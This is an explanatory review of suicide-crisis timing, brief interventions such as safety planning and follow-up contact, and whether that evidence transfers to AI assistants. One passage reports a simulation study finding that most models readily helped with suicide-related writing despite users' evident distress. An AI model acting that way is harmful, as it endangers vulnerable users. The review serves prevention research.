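# How AI Assistants Should Respond During a Suicidal Crisis: Evidence from Brief Suicide Interventions and the Problem of Long Conversations

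## Suicidal crises and long conversations with AI assistants

Anyone who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone who is, can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or call the local emergency number elsewhere.

A suicidal crisis is a period in which a person comes much closer than usual to acting on thoughts of suicide. Clinicians have developed brief, structured interventions to help people through such periods. These take between one and about twelve sessions or contacts and address suicide directly, whatever illness or trouble lies behind it. Many people in distress now also type their thoughts into AI assistants, general-purpose chat programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An assistant answers at any hour for as long as the person keeps writing, so a conversation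 that touches on suicide can last all evening. Whether an assistant can responsibly carry out any part of a brief intervention depends a good deal on how a crisis develops over time and what the software retains of the conversation.

The three most relevant interventions are safety planning, means counseling and follow-up contact. In safety planning, a person and a helper write down the person's warning signs, ways to cope, people and services to contact, and steps to make the surroundings safer. Means counseling is a conversation that helps the person put time and distance between themselves and lethal means. Follow-up contact consists of letters, texts, calls or other messages after the crisis to check on the person or show concern. Researchers have tested all three mainly as care provided by people, so the trial results may not apply when software provides it.

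### Ideation, intent, plan and attempt

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with intent or a plan. Intent is the degree to which a person means to act. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, Coppersmith and colleagues (2023) told participants that desire is how much they want to kill themselves, while intent is the extent to which they are actually going to do it. A person can have a strong desire to kill themselves and no intent to do so. Someone with a plan has gone further and worked out how they would act.

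A suicide attempt is an act of self-harm with at least some intent to die. Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients*, also recorded interrupted attempts, where someone or something else stopped the person at the last minute, and aborted attempts, where the person stopped themselves. The review *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* estimates that about a third of people with suicidal thoughts make an attempt.

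Several theories of suicide treat the four terms as successive stages. Bryan and colleagues tested this order by following 2,744 patients at US military primary care clinics for a year. Fifty-two patients reported an actual, interrupted or aborted attempt. Of these, 20 described thoughts first, then a plan, then the attempt, while 23 had thoughts but no plan, and nine reported neither beforehand. For 30 of the 52, the thoughts or planning began on the same day as the attempt or after it. The dates are uncertain because interviewers asked for them at six and twelve months, and about a third of the patients gave no follow-up data. Still, an assistant that took risk seriously only once a plan appeared would have overlooked most of the 52.

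### How quickly risk rises and falls

The acute-risk window is the period of minutes, hours or days in which a person's risk of acting on suicidal thoughts is well above their usual level. Its length is hard to measure. For decades, researchers asked people to look back over a month, a year or a lifetime, but their answers could not show changes within a day. Smartphones made it practical to ask several times a day.

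In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) followed 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year for 28 days, and 36 psychiatric inpatients admitted for suicide risk for stays that averaged about ten days. Participants were prompted to rate their suicidal thinking every four to eight hours. In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, and nearly every participant had at least one change of that size. Hopelessness, loneliness and the sense of being a burden also shifted within hours. These feelings were associated with suicidal thinking at the same moment but did little to predict how it would change next, which is a reason to doubt that a crisis can be forecast from a person's mood.

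Surveys four hours apart can miss an entire episode, so Coppersmith and colleagues combined five ordinary prompts a day with "bursts" of six surveys ten minutes apart. They recruited 105 adults online, all of whom had had active suicidal thoughts in the past week. Over 42 days, participants completed 20,255 surveys, rating their suicidal desire and intent from 0 to 10. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average. Intent faded faster than desire. A high rating of intent predicted later intent for only two to three hours, whereas desire predicted later desire for around twenty. Rises in desire also tended to precede rises in intent, and not the reverse. This link was strongest at an interval of two to three hours, which could give someone time to step in.

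The estimated duration of severe suicidal desire depended considerably on how often people were questioned. The statistical model's estimate was 9.5 hours using only the ordinary prompts and 1.4 hours using only the bursts of more frequent questions. I would not treat either figure as precise.

 

Each burst covered a single hour, so the shorter estimate depends heavily on the statistical model, and some of the apparent change may come from inconsistent use of the scale. Participants answered 39% of the surveys on average. The study did not track suicide attempts, so it measured how long intense thoughts last, which may differ from how long the danger of acting on them lasts.

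Evidence about the period just before a suicide attempt comes from interviews with survivors. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients at a university hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of an attempt. Thirty-nine of them (47.6%) said they attempted suicide within ten minutes of first thinking about it in that episode, and 61 (74.4%) said they did so within ten minutes of deciding to. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for a day or more. In *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues studied people in India who had attempted suicide and found that the median duration of the suicidal process was 30 minutes, with the middle half of the answers between five minutes and two hours.

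These are memories of an extreme moment, and Deisenhammer and colleagues acknowledge that survivors may have reasons to play it down or exaggerate it. Patients may also forget surges in suicidal urges by their next therapy appointment. In 2026 Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, described a study in which the highest suicidal urge between two sessions predicted later suicidal thoughts better than the average level of distress did.

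The interview studies probably also overrepresent short crises. If a crisis lasts long enough for a friend to notice and help, the person may never make an attempt, and so never be interviewed. "First thought" does not mean the person's first ever suicidal thought, since two thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before.

The one to three hours and the ten minutes are compatible, because Coppersmith and colleagues timed spells of intense suicidal thinking, whether or not they led to an attempt, while the Innsbruck interviews timed the run-up to an attempt. A person may feel a strong desire to die all evening and decide to act only in the last few minutes. Even then, the person may be ambivalent. According to *Ambivalence model of suicidality* (2024), some people set their ambivalence aside at that point without resolving it, and access to lethal means is arguably the most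 important factor in what happens next.

Beezhold, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture*, conclude from the interview studies that a clinician would have to discover a person's decision to attempt suicide within minutes, which is often impossible. That seems right for clinicians, but 80 of the 82 Innsbruck patients said they could have contacted somebody, and 63 did have some contact, mostly by telephone and mostly with a partner, relatives or friends. Sixteen spoke of their wish to die.

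### The weeks after leaving hospital

Suicide risk also changes over longer periods. It is especially high in the first weeks after a person leaves a psychiatric hospital, and shorter periods of acute risk can occur within those weeks. Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues (2026), in *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge*, cite a meta-analysis with pooled rates of about 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first week, 2,060 in the first month and 494 over one to five years. The first-week rate is annualized, so it shows how many suicides would occur if 100,000 people stayed at that week's level of risk for a full year. Over the week itself, it amounts to about 57 deaths per 100,000 people discharged, or roughly one in 1,800.

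*Early Post-Discharge Suicide in Mental Health Patients*, which draws on twenty years of national data from England and Wales, counted 826 patients who died by suicide within a week of discharge, just over half of them (428) within three days. Berge and colleagues studied 140 people in Sweden who died by suicide in 2015 within three months of leaving hospital, and found a median of 32 days between discharge and death, a figure kept down by the three-month limit. Doctors' notes of suicidal thoughts, plans or elevated risk at the last consultation had no clear association with how soon patients died, and the researchers suggest prompt follow-up for everyone rather than trying to single out those at higher risk. A passing remark about having come home from hospital last week is therefore worth an assistant's notice, even when the rest of the message is about something else.

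### What the software has to work with

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text piece by piece. Each message, from the user or the assistant, is one turn. A session is a single continuous chat, which may run to hundreds of turns.

For every reply, the software gives the model the conversation so far, and the model generates the next turn from that text. The model does not otherwise learn about the person during the session. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. If a conversation outgrows it, the software has to drop or condense part of the text, usually the oldest turns, and a disclosure from the first hour may be lost. The model also receives a system prompt before the conversation, which is a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the product. Users normally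 do not see these instructions, which can include directions for replying to someone who mentions suicide.

Some products also have memory, which stores notes or passages from earlier sessions and supplies them to the model in later ones. Without memory, an assistant has no record this morning of a crisis the person described last night. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) write in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that memory can help an assistant personalize support but can also carry harmful thinking from one conversation to the next.

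Companies use more than one safeguard, including safety training and risk classifiers. Safety training is additional training that makes some replies more likely, such as an expression of concern with a crisis number, and others less likely, such as information that could help a person harm themselves. A risk classifier is a separate program that checks messages for signs of danger and can trigger its own response. Claude's suicide and self-harm classifier, for example, triggers a banner with crisis resources. Either safeguard can fail while the other works, so a good reply may come without a banner, or a banner may appear beside a poor reply. Filters that examine one message at a time are common, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, but protection across many turns is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged difficulty maintaining safety over long conversations.

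A suicidal crisis of two or three hours can occur within a five-hour conversation. Suppose a person begins at eight in the evening with questions about a breakup. At nine they mention in passing that they would rather not wake up tomorrow. By ten their desire to die is strong and their intent is rising, and by midnight they are calmer and asking about something else. An assistant that judged risk from the opening turns would underestimate it by ten o'clock, and if it considered only the midnight turns, it would miss the crisis entirely. The person's desire to die could still be raised at that point, since it can stay so long after intent has dropped. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots on simulated users who may be at risk, gives a related reason for examining whole conversations: people may disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly and after many turns, and a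 reply that is harmless once can become harmful through repetition.

On the shorter timescale, however, the person may write nothing for ten minutes, so an assistant cannot count on taking part in the decisive moment. To help, a safety plan or more distance from lethal means has to be in place beforehand.

### How many people this concerns

The most widely used estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI reports that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Belli and colleagues translate the first figure into 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users.

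They describe these as people who express intent or a plan, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. Such conversations are rare, so a system that catches a useful share of them will also raise false alarms. A novelist or a worried parent might well trigger one. The system will also miss people who hint too faintly or never mention suicide. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and its users' behavior changed. The estimates are best read as orders of magnitude for one product at one time.

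Belli and colleagues cite a survey estimate that one in eight adolescents and young adults in the United States use chatbots for some form of mental health support. That includes everything from exam nerves to despair, and the estimate does not show how many had suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz write that people turn to chatbots because they are always available and seem private, because care is expensive and scarce, and because people fear that telling a professional will lead to an involuntary hospital stay. They add that for some people a chatbot is the only option available at that moment, even if it is not their first choice.

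## What trials of brief interventions show, and what carries over to software

Brief interventions probably prevent some repeat suicide attempts, but the average benefit is modest. The fullest recent summary, *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), covers 36 randomized trials published between 1993 and 2025, with more than 9,000 adults who had sought treatment after a suicide attempt. The comparison groups usually received ordinary care.

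Seventeen trials tested short talking therapies, averaging five sessions of about 80 minutes. Eleven tested remote contact, such as phone calls, letters and postcards. Four combined therapy with remote contact, and the remaining four tested other combinations, such as education about suicide followed by brief contacts.

### The pooled results

Thirty-three of the trials reported outcomes that the researchers could combine.

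| Outcome | Trials | Pooled result (95% confidence interval) | Average follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat suicide attempts | 23 | Odds ratio 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95) | 10 months |
| Suicidal ideation | 15 | Standardized mean difference −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.05) | 5 months |
| Self-harm | 4 | Odds ratio 0.66 (0.22 to 1.97) | 10 months |
| Linkage to mental health services | 6 | Odds ratio 2.25 (0.71 to 7.17) | 11 months |

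An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common after a brief intervention. The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals for self-harm and for linkage to services include 1, so the trials are compatible with no effect on either outcome.

The main result, an odds ratio of 0.72, is easy to mistake for a ratio of risks. Suppose that 15% of people in ordinary care make another attempt. Their odds are 15 to 85, or 0.176. Multiplying by 0.72 gives odds of 0.127 for people who receive a brief intervention, which is a risk of 11.3% (0.127 divided by 1.127). The difference is 3.7 percentage points, so about 27 people would have to receive the intervention for one fewer to make another attempt. At the ends of the confidence interval, that number would be 16 or 156.

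The 15% is only an illustration, and the number of people who must be treated to prevent one from making an attempt depends on it. If 5% would otherwise make an attempt, the same odds ratio puts that number at about 74. Many people who mention suicide to an AI assistant have probably never made an attempt, so their risk may well be lower than that of the patients in these trials.

Suicidal ideation scores were on average a fifth of a standard deviation lower in the treated groups than in the comparison groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had less severe suicidal thoughts than about 58% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no difference. This benefit shrank somewhat with longer follow-up, but the effect on repeat attempts did not clearly change over time.

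The trials do not establish that brief interventions work by getting people into treatment. Homan and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come less directly, for instance because continued contact eases isolation and shame. Six trials with such varied results are not enough to show how the interventions work.

### How firm the main result is

Small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. A statistical method called trim-and-fill tries to adjust for this. If the small published trials tend to show a benefit, imaginary trials with less favourable results are added and the average is recalculated. Here, adding four trials moved the odds ratio for repeat attempts from 0.72 to 0.84, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.15. With the same 15% starting risk, 12.9% of treated people would make another attempt, or one fewer for every 48 treated. The interval now includes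 the possibility of no benefit.

Homan and colleagues give this adjustment little weight because the method is unstable when trials differ as much as these do. When they left out one trial at a time, the odds ratio stayed between 0.68 and 0.78. This suggests that no single trial drives the result, but the check cannot detect unpublished trials. It seems prudent to treat 0.72 as the optimistic end of the plausible range.

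The paper also grades the certainty of its evidence inconsistently. The abstract rates the evidence on repeat attempts as moderate, while the results section rates overall certainty as low to very low across outcomes. Laura Hemming's commentary for the National Elf Service, *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, lists moderate certainty for ideation, where the abstract lists low. The lower grades are easier to defend because only seven of the 36 trials had a low risk of bias.

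The review also doesn't establish which type of intervention works best. The odds ratio for repeat attempts was 0.75 for short talking therapies (0.49 to 1.14, nine trials) and 0.96 for combinations of therapy and contact (0.28 to 3.32, four trials). These account for only 13 of the 23 trials. Homan and colleagues report no eligible trials for a separate analysis of contact from a distance, although they count eleven trials of that type overall. They acknowledge that there may have been too few trials to detect a difference between types, which is more convincing than their statement elsewhere that the interventions were equally effective whatever their type.

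### Why packages of care are hard to take apart

An assistant might be able to carry out one part of a brief intervention and not another, so it would help to know which parts are effective. Most trials, including the Emergency Department Safety Assessment and Follow-up Evaluation (ED-SAFE), test several parts at once. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) reports on ED-SAFE, which followed 1,376 adults who came to eight US emergency departments and had attempted suicide or had active suicidal ideation in the past week.

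The hospitals went through three phases. They first gave their usual care, then began screening every patient for suicide risk. In the third phase, they kept the screening and added a second risk assessment by a physician, a safety plan for patients to fill in on their own, and up to seven phone calls over the next year. Ten trained advisers, most of them psychologists with doctorates, made the calls and could also phone someone close to the patient.

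Over the year, 22.9% of patients in the ordinary-care phase attempted suicide, compared with 21.5% in the screening phase and 18.3% in the full-package phase. Compared with ordinary care, the full package meant one fewer person attempting suicide for every 22 treated, while screening alone made no measurable difference. Identifying people at risk does not seem to protect them unless they then get further help. But clinicians had already recognized the risk in everyone who joined the study, so the comparison could not show what screening does for people whose risk would otherwise go unnoticed.

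The phases ran one after another and people were not randomly assigned to them, which weakens the evidence for the package. The confidence interval for the relative risk of an attempt, 0.63 to 1.02, just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Five people died by suicide, two from the ordinary-care phase and three from the last phase, far too few to show any effect on deaths.

Delivery was also inconsistent. Only 17 patients' records showed that a physician had used the standardized second assessment. Of the patients who completed the first call, 37% said they had received a written safety plan, and about four in ten patients in the last phase never completed a call. The advisers left voicemails and sent letters to patients they could not reach, and Miller and colleagues think these expressions of concern may have helped on their own. They say they cannot separate the contributions of the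 three components.

ED-SAFE 2, published in 2023, addressed a somewhat narrower question. Universal screening was already routine when the trial began, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health's summary, *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk*. Eight emergency departments then introduced a quality improvement program and safety planning that clinicians and patients did together. Ordinary hospital staff delivered the care.

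The main outcome was death by suicide or a suicide-related hospital visit within six months. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (2024), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that this outcome followed 21% of patient visits at baseline, 22% while the hospitals were introducing the changes, and 15.3% once the changes were established. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* describes the result as a 43% decrease, which is the decrease in the adjusted odds. The percentage of visits followed by the outcome fell by about 27%.

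The later trial makes it more plausible that joint safety planning helps, but the plans were introduced alongside staff training, redesigned routines and regular checks. Trainers reviewed the clinicians' safety plans every month and gave feedback. Since outcomes improved only in the final phase, practice and supervision may have mattered as much as the plan. Also, nearly all of the outcome events were hospital visits, and a person can avoid a hospital for reasons other than feeling better.

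The same program can produce very different results in different trials. Gysin-Maillart, Schwab and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Brief Therapy for Patients Who Attempt Suicide*, tested the Attempted Suicide Short Intervention Program (ASSIP), three therapy sessions followed by two years of personal letters. *Cost-effectiveness of a Brief Structured Intervention Program*, a later analysis of the same trial, reports five suicide attempts in the ASSIP group and 41 in a comparison group of similar size. Homan and colleagues list two later ASSIP trials, from 2022 and 2025, as finding no benefit.

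In *Alterations in sample selection and low adherence to psychotherapy manuals*, the program's developers (Gysin-Maillart, Walther and colleagues, 2025) attribute the 2025 result to a different selection of patients and to therapists who did not keep to the manual. They have a stake in that explanation, and the first trial may also have overestimated the effect by chance. If the developers are right, trained therapists working from a manual can lose most of an intervention's effect, so it isn't safe to assume that software following the same outline will keep it.

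### Evidence from software

Only one of the 36 trials used digital technology. *Randomised controlled trial of a brief theory-based online intervention to reduce self-harm* (Keyworth, Leather and colleagues, 2025) tested an online version of an exercise previously done on paper. Participants chose from 13 situations in which they might feel an urge to harm themselves and linked each one to a response, as in "if this happens, then I will do that". The paper version had reduced self-harm among patients who had recently been in hospital for it. In most cases, a member of staff had presented the exercise face to face.

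The online trial recruited 1,040 UK adults with a history of self-harm from a survey company's panel. Half received this exercise and half received a similar one about physical activity. Six months later, the groups did not differ significantly in suicidal ideation, suicide attempts or self-injury without suicidal intent. Lack of effort does not explain this result, since 88% of the first group made at least one plan.

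The loss of a human helper might explain this, but so might the change in participants. Only 40% had ever attempted suicide, and many had not self-harmed recently. The researchers changed the medium, the setting and the people at once, so we can't tell from the trial which change mattered.

A wider set of digital trials had similar results. In *Digital Interventions for Suicide Prevention*, Burr, Yu and colleagues (2025) pooled 16 trials of apps and online programs from before 2022, with 5,426 participants. Suicidal ideation fell slightly more with the programs than without them, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations. The programs beat a waiting list by 0.28 standard deviations but did no better than usual care or an alternative activity. Too few trials reported suicide attempts for the researchers to pool those results.

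These programs mostly offered fixed exercises, while today's assistants can respond to what a person writes. That could make them more helpful, but it also gives them more ways to go wrong. Randomized trials of conversational AI have begun to appear for other problems, such as anxiety, though easing anxiety is very different from getting someone safely through a suicidal crisis. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes a trial from April 2026 whose investigators saw such a system mainly as an addition to care or an early form of help.

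### Whether to wait for trials

The first argument for careful use of software before it has been tested in trials is that few people receive any of this care. Homan and colleagues report that about a third of people get outpatient treatment after a suicide attempt. Burr and colleagues cite a review in which only 26% of people who died by suicide had been in contact with mental health services in the year before. Human programs are also hard to expand. *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* calls ED-SAFE resource-intensive and difficult to sustain without research support.

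Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, argue for large-scale self-help because software is cheap to copy and available at night. Their evidence gives this argument limited support, because it comes from 20 psychology professionals who tried the chatbot and rated it about 6 out of 7. Professionals can judge whether a reply sounds supportive, but their ratings cannot show whether it would have helped someone in danger.

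A better argument for not waiting is that people already tell assistants about suicidal thoughts, and the assistant has to reply. Refusing to engage or giving only a crisis number is also an intervention that needs evidence. Developers therefore have to choose among imperfectly tested replies while the trials are under way.

However, human contact may be what makes brief interventions work. Hemming, in the National Elf Service commentary, asks whether people benefit from the content of the interventions or from knowing that somebody has not forgotten them. The caring letters that inspired much of this field included no therapy and no request for a reply. Software could easily produce the same words, but no person would have remembered the recipient. An assistant that talks with someone all night might also replace a call to a friend.

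The trials do not show which of these views is right. The strongest signal in the 2026 review came from structured talking therapies, which suggests that content matters, but a therapist was usually in the room. None of the reviewed trials compared software with a person delivering the same content.

How much an assistant helps depends largely on what it replaces. A small benefit is worth having for someone who would otherwise have no help, and the comparisons with waiting lists offer some support for expecting one, though such comparisons tend to overstate a treatment's effect. The digital trials give no reason to expect an improvement for someone who would otherwise have talked to a friend or a clinician.

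When an assistant is widely used, even a small effect on suicide risk can help or harm many people. Among 100,000 people with a 5% risk of a suicide attempt, an assistant that lowered the risk to 4.8% would result in 200 fewer people making an attempt, while one that raised it to 5.2% would result in 200 more. A conventional trial would need more than 180,000 people in each group to reliably detect a change that small. Neither good intentions nor the satisfaction of a few hundred users would show whether an assistant was lowering or raising the risk.

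### The transfer test

The transfer test is a set of five questions for judging whether evidence from human-delivered care carries over to an AI assistant. It applies to one step of care at a time, such as asking about intent or suggesting a way to cope, because an assistant may be suited to only some steps.

1. Are the people alike?
2. Does the effect depend on a human deliverer?
3. Can the assistant perform the step faithfully?
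4. What does an error cost?
5. Who notices and answers for failure?

The answers should not be added up into a score. A step with little evidence may still be reasonable if mistakes are harmless and easy to spot, but even good trial results should count for little if a mistake could be fatal and nobody would notice it.

The people in the trials were mostly adults who had already received hospital care. Assistants also talk to teenagers, people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, and people whose risk is rising during the conversation. The evidence for young people is thinner, and the digital programs that Burr and colleagues reviewed showed no benefit for adolescents. Hospital staff also usually begin a brief intervention after the worst of the crisis has passed, whereas an assistant may be talking to someone whose risk is still acute.

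How much an intervention depends on a human delivering it will vary from step to step. A written list of coping strategies can be useful when its author is absent, but a message that says "we are thinking of you" may lose its meaning if no one is. Where no trial has tested the words separately from the person delivering them, the effect might depend on that person, and a developer should not promise the benefit seen in human care.

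An assistant may know the outline of a safety plan and still carry it out poorly, by accepting vague answers or missing that the person has stopped taking part. Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) note in *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals* that the quality of a safety plan depends strongly on the professional's training. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in mental health crises and found that most models were too willing to help with suicide-related writing tasks, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

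How much harm an error does depends on the step and the moment. A dull suggestion for passing the next hour does little harm, because the person can ignore it. False reassurance to someone whose suicidal intent is rising may lead to a death. Software can also repeat a mistake more widely than a clinician can, since the same flaw may affect every similar conversation until someone corrects it.

Human trials and consumer products differ most in who is responsible for the person's safety. In ED-SAFE, the advisers had weekly supervision, an independent board monitored safety, and interviewers who detected suicide risk connected the person to a hotline at once. Dimeff, Koerner and colleagues (2024), in *A Suicide Prevention Digital Technology for Individuals Experiencing an Acute Suicide Crisis*, studied software for suicidal patients, but in emergency departments with staff nearby. When someone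 chats privately with a consumer product, usually nobody else is watching. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, set out to add clinicians to a mental health chatbot for this reason, and they describe research on human oversight as still limited. A company cannot claim the safety record of monitored trials until it can say who would learn that a reply had failed, and how soon.

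## Recognizing risk and asking about it

Someone who writes that they would rather not wake up tomorrow may want to die or may only be worn out. A clinician who heard this would usually respond to the feeling first and then ask directly about suicide. Asking is probably the easiest step of suicide care for software to take over, provided that a person who answers yes then gets useful help.

### From a hint to a direct question

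NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, guidance for mental health practitioners, recommends working out what a person means by a remark such as "there's not much point any longer". It suggests introducing the subject as something ordinary, by saying that many people think about ending their lives and asking whether this person has too. The guidance warns against asking "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?", because the wording makes it harder to say yes.

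After that, many clinicians follow the order of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, an interview widely used in hospitals and research. Its questions start with the least severe suicidal ideation and progress to the most severe.

| Level | A plain way to ask |
|---|---|
| Wish to be dead | Have you wished you were dead, or that you could fall asleep and not wake up? |
| Active thoughts | Have you had thoughts of killing yourself? |
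| Method | Have you thought about how you might do it? |
| Intent | Have you had any intention of acting on these thoughts? |
| Plan | Have you worked out the details, and do you mean to carry them out? |

In the short version of the scale, the interviewer asks everyone the first two questions. If the person reports active suicidal thoughts, the interviewer asks the other three. If not, the interviewer skips those three but still asks about past attempts and preparations, which matter whatever the person is thinking now.

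The levels describe severity, and Bryan and colleagues found that people do not always pass through them in order. Asking about method requires more care in a chat than in a clinic. The assistant asks only to learn what should be put out of reach, so it has no reason to ask for details about the method and should never supply any.

Asking all five questions in a row would follow the scale but make for a poor conversation. *Predicting short-term suicide risk* argues that asking about suicidal ideas should be a gradual, empathic exploration rather than a yes-or-no interrogation. NHS England accepts specific questions about thoughts, intent and plans only within a broader conversation, and it prefers open questions such as "What is on your mind at the moment about suicide?" An assistant should therefore probably ask one question per turn, tied to what the person has just written. It also has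 less information than a clinician, who can hear a person's voice drop or see them look away.

Even an AI assistant that was better at picking up hints would still need to ask directly about suicide. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* describes a language model that estimated people's need for support from what they wrote about themselves. Without a direct question about suicide, the model tended to miss suicidal thoughts in particular, and adding one significantly improved its estimates. People often don't volunteer such thoughts, and professionals don't always raise them. McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) screened 319 video-recorded visits to UK mental health services for *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* and found exchanges about suicidal ideation in 77.

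When someone is asked about suicidal thoughts, a no is weaker evidence than a yes. AusDoc's *Landmark study shakes long-held view on risks of suicide ideation* describes Australian research in which most people who died by suicide had denied suicidal ideation, while almost none of the patients who disclosed it went on to die by suicide. People can deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear, or because they aren't having them yet. Suicidal intent can rise and fall within a few hours, so an assistant may need to ask again if the person's messages become darker, even an hour after a truthful no.

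### Whether asking causes harm

*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviews 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation as a result of asking. The papers covered adolescents and adults, some of them at high risk. Many doctors have worried that asking could plant the idea. In a survey cited in the review, a third of 103 general practitioners in England believed that such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm.

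Dazzi and colleagues also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal ideation. The evidence for this is weaker because several of the 13 papers tested much more than asking about suicide. One evaluated a school education program, another evaluated telephone counseling, and two tested follow-up calls after a suicide attempt. Any improvement in those participants may have come from the help they received rather than from being asked.

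The best-known study in the review, by Gould and colleagues in 2005, comes closer to isolating the effect of asking about suicide. About 1,170 high-school students answered a questionnaire that asked about suicide, a similar number answered one that did not, and both groups reported on their suicidal thoughts two days later. Students who had been asked about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. Dazzi and colleagues describe lower distress among the students asked about suicide, but *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* limits that benefit to high-risk students, such as those with depression or a previous attempt.

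Later reviews had similar findings. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled the results of 13 articles and found no significant harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found a small drop in suicidal ideation, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and lower odds of suicidal behavior (odds ratio 0.71).

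An average can stay almost the same even when some people get worse. One study in the 2014 review followed 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts, who rated their suicidality before and after each research assessment. Ratings rose in 16.4% of 764 sessions and fell in 17.5%, so the average barely changed, but 44 of the women felt more suicidal after at least one session. The study had no comparison group, and because these ratings shift within hours, some would have risen and others fallen even without an assessment.

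Individual trials are also too small to rule out modest harm. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, a randomized trial among London primary care patients with signs of depression, concluded that screening did not appear to induce feelings that life is not worth living. Shaughnessy, a professor of family medicine at Tufts University, reports figures from what appears to be the same trial. At follow-up, 28.0% of one group and 24.1% of the other said they had felt that way in the past two weeks. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial had only an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase.

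The evidence favors asking about suicidal thoughts when the risk of asking is compared with the risk of not asking. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that nobody can rule out that a particular participant will die by suicide after being asked. No study could rule that out, but nobody can rule out a death that results from not asking either, so the decision has to rest on comparing the two risks.

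Much of this evidence should apply to an AI assistant. Gould's students answered a questionnaire, and *The Impact of Family Factors on Adolescent Intensive Outpatient Psychotherapy Outcomes* reports that clinics have adapted a four-item suicide screener for use online and on paper, though nobody has yet compared the formats directly. The question therefore seems harmless even when no person asks it aloud. Asking more than once also seems acceptable. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study in which children who completed more screenings were no more likely to screen positive.

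The research on asking about suicide applies less well to AI assistants when the person says yes, because research teams generally arrange for someone to respond. SEYLE, a school-based study of suicide prevention, had a plan to identify distressed participants and transfer them to support. These studies do not show whether asking is safe when the assistant then refuses to engage or gives an irrelevant reply.

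### Why risk scores say little about one person

Asking whether someone is having suicidal thoughts tonight is different from predicting whether they will attempt suicide. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from fifty years of research and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome. No category of risk factor was a much better predictor than the others, and accuracy had not improved over time.

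The average study in that analysis followed people for nearly ten years. Depression or a past attempt may help estimate a person's risk over a decade, but neither distinguishes a dangerous evening from a calm one. Franklin and colleagues hoped that machine learning would improve prediction because it can combine many factors at once.

Machine learning has not yet predicted suicide and self-harm reliably. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies with 35 million records. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients over time, the algorithms flagged about 45% of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide (sensitivity) and classified the rest, more than half, as low risk. They correctly classified 93% to 95% of the people who did neither as low risk (specificity).

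False alarms are also a problem. The positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, is how much a flag multiplies the odds of the outcome. Spittal and colleagues found ratios between about 6 and 10. If 2% of a group will die by suicide within a year, roughly the rate after hospital treatment for self-harm, a ratio of 10 raises the probability for a flagged patient to 17%. In the general population, where the yearly figure is about 0.01%, the same flag raises it to 0.1%. Using a different method, *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* estimated that 34 of 35 predictions of suicide are likely to be false.

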